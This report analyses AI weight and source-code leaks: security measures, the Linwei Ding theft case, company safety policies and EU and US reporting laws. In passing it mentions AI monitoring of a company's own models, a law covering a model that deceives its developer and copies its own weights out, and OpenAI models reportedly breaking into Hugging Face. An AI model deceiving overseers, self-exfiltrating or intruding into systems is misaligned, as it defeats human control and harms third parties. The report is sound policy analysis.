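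Requiring a second person's approval protects against both mistakes and deliberate leaks. In the earlier example of 20 employees, the chance that at least one wrongly released a model was 64%. If a release required two of them to agree, the chance that at least two made the same mistake would be about 26%. Those two would also have to find each other, so the real risk would be lower. The benefit disappears if people approve requests without reading them.

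Requiring staff to request access to the weights mainly burdens people who study them directly, for example to learn how a model represents an idea, and engineers who have to repair a fault at night. Most other staff would rarely need access.

Compartmentalising insights slows research much more, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Researchers may repeat another team's work, or never learn that it failed. Compartments also reduce openness within the company, so an employee who sees only one part of a project is less likely to notice a danger in another. Anthropic has promised to show at least 200 employees the full version of each of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. This makes the reports easier to leak but gives more people a chance to object, and a leaked report does far less damage than leaked weights.

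### Checking software packages

Before a company publishes a program, an automatic check can compare every file in the package with an approved list and stop the release if any file isn't on it. It can also raise an alarm when the package suddenly grows. The check takes seconds and adds almost no work for researchers, apart from an occasional false alarm. It would probably have caught the packaging error that exposed Claude Code.

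Security plans cover incoming software more thoroughly than outgoing software. Anthropic's 2024 plan included scanning outside packages before download and requiring a record of each package's origin. Such a record helps detect tampering, but an authentic package can still contain a private file. At their third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add audits of outside components and a freeze on the versions in use. These measures delay researchers who want to try a new tool, and a freeze can also delay security updates.

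The experts in the 2026 study rated misconfigured systems among the few weaknesses that attackers of every level could exploit. Fixing these systems is a sensible first step for a company, since guards and shielded rooms are of little use if it publishes the files by accident.

### Encryption and hardware locks

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls that computer may then be able to copy them.

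Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, is meant to protect a model's weights while the model is running. The weights stay encrypted in ordinary memory, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the computer's other software cannot read. Before the chip receives the key, it sends a signed report of which program it is running. A separate key server checks the report and releases the key only if the program is unchanged and the chip is on the approved list. Someone who copied the encrypted weights to another machine could not use them without the key.

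Encryption in use is the closest thing to a safeguard that still works after a leak, but it fails if someone obtains the key, finds a flaw in the chip or gets an approved program to output the weights. RAND's third level for insights therefore includes splitting keys among several holders, so that no one can decrypt the material alone. Encryption in use also does little to protect source code, which programmers must be able to read and edit.

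The protected area slows research because engineers can't easily look inside it when something goes wrong. Approving a hosted model's program is a small burden because the same program runs for weeks, but researchers may change their code many times a day, and each change could need fresh approval.

In February 2026 Anthropic considered studying whether confidential computing could cover all its model research and development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In April it announced two other projects. One was a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which helps detect tampering but does not prevent copying.

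### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are so large, a company can slow down copying by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. If it allowed 10 gigabytes a day, someone would need 200 days to copy a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 50 days at half a byte each, which gives the company much longer to notice. The same limit would not delay a leak of source code, and a company running a busy service can't set it very low because the servers have to send answers to customers.

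To protect code and documents, companies need controls that depend on content. RAND's third level for insights includes software that blocks transfers of sensitive files, and restrictions on removable drives, copying text and taking screenshots. These controls make it harder for researchers to work with outside colleagues, and the software sometimes blocks harmless files.

At the fourth level, developers disconnect the most important systems from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future" (Anthropic, 2026). It did not say how large the slowdown was. It had also put off most of the physical security that such a site would need.

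At this level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. Anthropic already relies on AI to write most of Claude Code, so a ban would seriously hurt a similar developer that had no good model to run inside the isolated network. The leading companies could run their own models there.

### Vetting and monitoring staff

Vetting starts with checks on new employees and becomes more intrusive at each level. The third level adds spot checks and software that looks for unusual behaviour, such as an employee opening files unrelated to their work. The fourth requires staff to report certain relationships, submit publications for review and take holidays, during which a colleague may notice something odd. The fifth adds government security clearance or an equivalent.

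Strict vetting slows hiring and may exclude talented people, especially those from other countries. Publication reviews limit what outside researchers learn about how the models work. Monitoring can discourage legitimate whistleblowers, who may behave much like leakers when they gather evidence. RAND's 2026 report includes protection for whistleblowers from the second level upwards. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy and promises to protect those who use it.

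Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or by its own models. This system, which the company calls "eyes on everything", should make a long series of thefts easier to spot, but it won't catch an engineer who describes an insight to a friend in person. The records would also be very valuable to a thief.

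### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service, and continued for about a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors counted more than 500 files at trial. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. The files described the chips and software in Google's supercomputers for training AI, but do not seem to have included any model's weights.

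While still working at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese technology company and founded another. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his identity card so that he would appear to be in the office while he was in China.

A San Francisco jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood.

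On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge considered the recommended range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

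Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about the access, many other people could have taken the same documents.

Several of RAND's third-level measures, including compartments, blocks on file transfers and monitoring of unusual behaviour, address this kind of theft. But a system that checked only for data going to another company might have missed Ding's transfers, because he used Google's own cloud service.

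Ding stole the files for business purposes, and there is no sign that he published them. Someone who wanted to publish them could have used the same access and would have needed much less time, because a leaker does not have to build a start-up first. The threat of prison may also deter a leaker less than the law suggests, since Ding received less than one year in total although each trade-secret count carried up to ten.

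### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, links security to what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include controls against the theft of weights.

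Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level for two more dangerous kinds of model: those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone, because rivals with weaker protections might overtake the company.

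Earlier versions of the policy were stricter on this point. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if the required protections were not ready in time. The current policy keeps a narrower promise to delay if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Since several companies are close to the frontier of AI capability, that condition may never be met.

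Anthropic has also changed its position on insiders. In May 2025 it said that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. For models that automate research, it now recommends that the industry guard against every insider, including a company's chief executive. The blogger thezvi approved of this change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

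The policy's requirements on theft apply to weights. Source code and insights get less formal protection, although the 2024 plan did cover access to training techniques. Anthropic's newer security goals, due by July 2027, include protecting the training process as well as the weights. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. It has not published the full list, partly to avoid helping attackers. It calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

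Anthropic mostly checks its own compliance. About once a year, it hires an outside organisation to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that organisation does not judge the results. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has reached the research-automation threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for one. Otherwise, the policy does not require Anthropic to have an outsider judge whether its weights are secure.

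The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls before the company deploys a model that reaches the High danger level. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate protections. The framework also calls for regular outside security audits, but it leaves the final decisions to OpenAI's leadership and allows the company to relax the requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

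The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about level two for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, level three for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level four for those that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic's policy, it focuses on the theft of weights. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind sets a separate security level for source code.

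### How secure the companies are

The most recent outside estimate, from December 2026, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's third security level. That is at least a level below what Anthropic recommends for models that can automate research. Anthropic thinks its own systems could do this as soon as early 2027, several months before its deadline for its main security improvements.

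No comparable public estimate seems to exist for how well these companies protect their code and insights. A company's security level for weights is a poor guide to this, since Anthropic has accidentally published Claude Code's source code more than once without any known loss of its weights.

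## What do governments require, and what have they done?

Laws on AI leaks mostly cover model weights and barely cover source code. In California, a developer must report stolen weights only if someone is hurt as a result, and New York will apply the same test from January 2027. European rules call for earlier notice from companies that have signed a code of practice. Governments can also fine a developer or order it to switch off its service, but that does little about copies other people already have.

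### Two letters from Congress

On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and gave him nine days to answer nine questions (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether researchers could have used the model on Meta's own computers instead of downloading it.

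After LLaMA leaked, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely, and criticised the company for apparently releasing it without seriously assessing that risk.

Meta does not seem to have published a reply. Six weeks later, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. The two senators proposed a bill in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The bill has not become law.

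Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic on 2 April 2026, two days after the Claude Code leak. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reports that he asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and the chance of further attacks, and why the company had relaxed some of its safety policies. Gottheimer warned that the United States would lose a military advantage if someone replicated Claude, though nobody could have done so from the leak because it exposed the harness and not the model.

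Anthropic does not seem to have answered this letter in public either. The statement in the Axios article, which promised measures to prevent another leak, came two days before the letter. Gottheimer later praised the company in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, but that exchange was about confidentiality terms that had kept Anthropic's partners from sharing information about software flaws.

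A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force unless a committee follows it with a subpoena. These two letters put some public pressure on the companies, but there is no sign that either led to a penalty or a new rule.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An explanatory passage in the Act lists accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers to consider, and suggests securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights. The security duty could therefore extend to training code, though it is less clear that it extends to a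 harness.

The duty to report is narrower. Developers must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure, so a leak that has not yet caused such harm does not clearly qualify.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further and commits signatories to sending a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code gives the removal of a model's weights as an example of such a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and would have to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

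The code's security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. This exception makes sense for deliberate releases, since there is little point in guarding a model that is worse than a free one. But its wording doesn't exclude leaked models, so one company's leak could arguably exempt its rivals' less capable models from the commitments.

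### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 calculations to train, and some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

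The two laws define a reportable leak in the same words, and neither definition mentions source code. In AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the phrase. SB 53's whistleblower section also counts loss of property, but its reporting duty doesn't.

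If a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, and this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it even if no one has been hurt. This rule could cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer, but it would not cover a person who stole the same file.

Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft of weights doesn't count as one until somebody has been hurt. So if a company learned that a criminal group had stolen its model and was preparing an attack, neither law would clearly require it to warn the police.

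The laws may matter more for preventing leaks than for reporting them. Large developers must publish and follow a plan that includes how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Neither state sets a minimum level of security, but a company that breaks its own plan can be fined even if the resulting leak harms nobody, so a promise that used to be voluntary is now partly enforceable. The drawback is that a company with a vague plan is at less risk of a fine than one with a precise plan.

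| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers protect? | The model and its infrastructure, possibly including training code | Unreleased weights, under the company's own plan | Unreleased weights, under the company's own plan |
| Must harm occur before a leak is reportable? | Yes under the Act; no under the code, if weights are taken | Yes, death or bodily injury | Yes, death or bodily injury |
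| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; five days under the code for stolen weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In both states, developers with lower revenue have the same duty to report, but the fines apply only to the large ones.

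### Export controls and published files

Export controls let the US government require a licence before someone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can also apply inside the country. If a company shows controlled source code to a foreign employee in California, the law generally treats this as an export to that employee's country.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended these controls to weights. A company would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule did not cover models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

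Even if the rule had survived, it would have been of little use after a leak. US export regulations generally do not cover "published" software or technology, meaning material available to the public without restrictions, for example on an open website. The definition describes how the material became available and does not mention the owner's consent. No court seems to have decided whether stolen weights count as published, but a control on a file that anyone can download would be very hard to enforce either way.

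The US government had this problem with encryption in the 1990s. In 1991, when US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken export law. They closed the case in 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world were using the program.

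### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department first used its export powers against hosted models on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic began selling its model Fable 5. The department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States.

Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that the department cited its power over technology that might reach a foreign military or intelligence service. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, and Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found a way round them. Anthropic believed that Amazon's warning had prompted the order, and disputed how serious the finding was.

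Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Five senators describe what followed in a letter published in August by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days. A group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

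The senators accepted that the security concern might have been real, but objected that nobody outside the government knew the standard for imposing such an order, who made the decision or how a company could appeal. They also feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn without notice, and pointed out that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise is weak evidence at best, since share prices move for many reasons.

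No weights had leaked, and the order worked only because every user depended on a service Anthropic could switch off. If the weights of Mythos 5 had been on a public website, the same order would have cut off Anthropic's paying customers but not the people who had downloaded the file.

After a public leak, the government could still prosecute the leaker and make a large model harder to run by controlling access to chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Such a rule could slow a foreign company trying to serve a leaked trillion-weight model to millions of customers. It would not affect someone running a small model on a laptop, and a single server is much easier to hide than a data centre.

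### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would require a report as soon as someone takes a model's weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said the break-in was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

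The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of its definition of a critical safety incident from the state laws but drops the words about death and injury, so unauthorised access to the weights would be enough to qualify. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had happened, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day in violation. The bill does not cover leaks of source code.

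The bill would also give the Commerce Department emergency power to suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a new finding. The department would have to give its reasons in writing, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Companies that ignored an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

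These limits address several of the senators' complaints about the June order. But the power applies to developers, so it could not stop a criminal from running a leaked copy or make a website take one down. After a leak, the department would have to be careful that an order did not hurt defenders who relied on the official version while attackers kept using the stolen one.

The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass in its original form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September it was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's July summary lists the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as targets.

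On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would keep stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text ten days later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take office in January, someone will have to introduce it again.

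The US federal government does not yet have a general law on leaks of AI source code. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the government's main attempts to override the states' AI laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. The laws of California and New York therefore still stand.

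### Two imagined leaks

Suppose a large Californian company has customers in New York and Europe, is listed on a US stock exchange and has signed the EU's code of practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that a departing engineer has published the code it uses to train its models.

None of the AI laws clearly requires a report. The company might have to tell the AI Office if the engineer's actions amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, but the code of practice was written mainly with weights in mind. Investors might hear about it first, because US securities rules give a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. These rules cover source code as well as weights because they concern the company's value rather than the danger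 to the public.

Suppose the engineer publishes the weights instead. Three weeks later, at 9 a.m. on 22 March, the company learns that someone has been seriously injured in an attack that used a copy of them.

| Who must be told | Deadline if nobody has been hurt | Deadline after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, under the code of practice | 6 March | 6 April for a report on the injury |
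| California's Office of Emergency Services | No report due | 6 April |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | No report due | 25 March, 9 a.m. |
| US Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act were law | 4 March, 9 a.m. | Already told |
| Investors | Four business days after the company finds the leak material | The same, if it has not already disclosed the leak |

The company may also have to notify European data protection authorities within 72 hours if outsiders can extract personal data from the weights. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the company would have to check what its model had memorised.

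For three weeks, the AI Office would have official notice of the leak, while the two American states would have to learn of it from the news. They would probably hear within hours, because a public leak of a leading model would be impossible to miss. But they would lack information that only the company has, such as what the model can do without its filters and which of its dangers the company has already found. The missing report would matter even more if the engineer had sold the weights secretly, because it is possible that nobody outside the company would know.

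### Who answers for altered copies?

Suppose that the attacker used an altered version of the company's model. An anonymous programmer had downloaded the weights, trained the model to stop refusing requests, and put the new version on a foreign website, where the attacker found it.

The attacker is responsible for the attack under ordinary criminal law, but responsibility for the model is much less clear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on whoever trained a frontier model using more than 10^26 calculations. The programmer used only a tiny fraction of that, so probably has no duties under either law. The original company might still have to report the injury, because the altered copy is arguably one of "its" models, but it cannot monitor what the copy does. The RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, and does not allow victims to sue under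 it.

The European Commission has a more precise test. Its July 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10^26 calculations, the threshold is 10^26. One Nvidia H200 chip running for ten hours at about 400 trillion calculations a second does 1.4 × 10^19. The programmer would have to run that job about seven million times to reach the threshold. The test is sensible for deciding who must write technical documentation, but it leaves out nearly everyone who removes safeguards.

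Europe's new product liability rules may fill part of this gap. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. A company that substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it to others, is liable as its maker. If the product came from a stolen copy, the original maker could defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the market. But the rules don't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business, and a victim cannot sue a programmer whom nobody can identify.

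An American victim could sue the original company for negligence. The company would reply that two strangers broke the law between its mistake and the injury, which often defeats such a claim. The victim would have a better chance if the company could have foreseen what happened. Hawley and Blumenthal made essentially this argument against Meta when they wrote that it must have anticipated the abuse of LLaMA. The argument would be stronger today because any developer now knows that people remove the safeguards from popular models within days.

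### What the rules miss

The state laws would not have required anyone to report either of the leaks that prompted the letters from Congress. Claude Code is software and has no weights, and LLaMA was trained with too little computation to be covered. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10^23 calculations, or roughly 1/180 of the threshold in California and New York and 1/18 of the EU's.

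This was probably the right result for LLaMA, since nobody has shown that the leak caused serious harm. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A small model specialised in biology could stay below every threshold and still be more worrying than a large model that writes advertisements.

It is reasonable for the AI laws to leave out a harness's source code, because a leak adds little danger and the public usually finds out quickly. Leaving out a new training method is harder to defend. If a rival laboratory or a foreign government secretly obtained the method behind a company's lead, it could affect competition more than the theft of one model would, and the AI laws would not clearly require the company to tell any government.

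The American definitions are also weak on accidents, because they refer to "unauthorized access" and "exfiltration", terms that fit theft better than a packaging error. If a company put its own weights on a public server by mistake, it could argue that the people who downloaded them had not broken in. A court might well reject this argument, but adding the words "or accidental publication" to the FRONTIER Act could prevent it.

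The reports also stay largely secret. California and New York exempt them from public-records laws, and officials may pass them on to other agencies but do not have to. A hospital that needs to prepare for attacks with a stolen model therefore has no right to a warning. Some secrecy is necessary, because other thieves could use a detailed report to get in. A short public notice naming the model and its main dangers would avoid most of that risk.

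### The case against stricter rules

Openness has benefits, which Hawley and Blumenthal acknowledged while criticising Meta's release. They wrote that access to a full model allows research that is harder to do with closed systems, and that keeping AI in the hands of a few companies could weaken competition. A company that faced heavy penalties for any leak could protect itself by no longer giving weights to outside researchers. Meta's programme for LLaMA was badly protected, but it let universities study a model they could never have afforded to train.

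Stricter rules could also affect people who publish their own models. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report on the model's risks. This is a modest burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. It would be a serious burden for a university, but the threshold of 10^26 calculations excludes nearly all academic projects. The RAISE Act also exempts academic research, but only at accredited colleges in New York. If legislators lowered the threshold to cover models like LLaMA, they would need a much broader exemption.

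Technology companies object to having different rules in every state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the industry group CCIA, argued at a debate in December 2026 that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small firms. This is a fair complaint about AI regulation in general but a weak objection to the rules on leaks, which apply only to companies that train the largest models. For these companies, the practical difference between the two states' rules is that California requires a report within 15 days and New York within three, so meeting the shorter deadline satisfies both.

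Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued in the same debate against a three-year ban on states making their own rules, and called three years "a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Stolen weights are a clear example, since a file published in California is available in Utah a moment later.

Export controls on weights impose a much heavier burden than incident reports. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and the June order cut off Anthropic's own staff as well as its customers. A permanent rule like this would make it difficult for American and foreign scientists to work on the same model. It would also do nothing about files that were already public.

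Requiring developers to report stolen weights within a few days, before anyone is hurt, would burden them far less. It would not restrict deliberate publication, because a developer who chooses to release a model has no theft to report. The main risk is that companies would file many trivial reports to be safe, for example whenever an employee opened the wrong folder. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a report only when someone has copied the weights or could have done so, a narrower standard than "unauthorized access" in the current bill.
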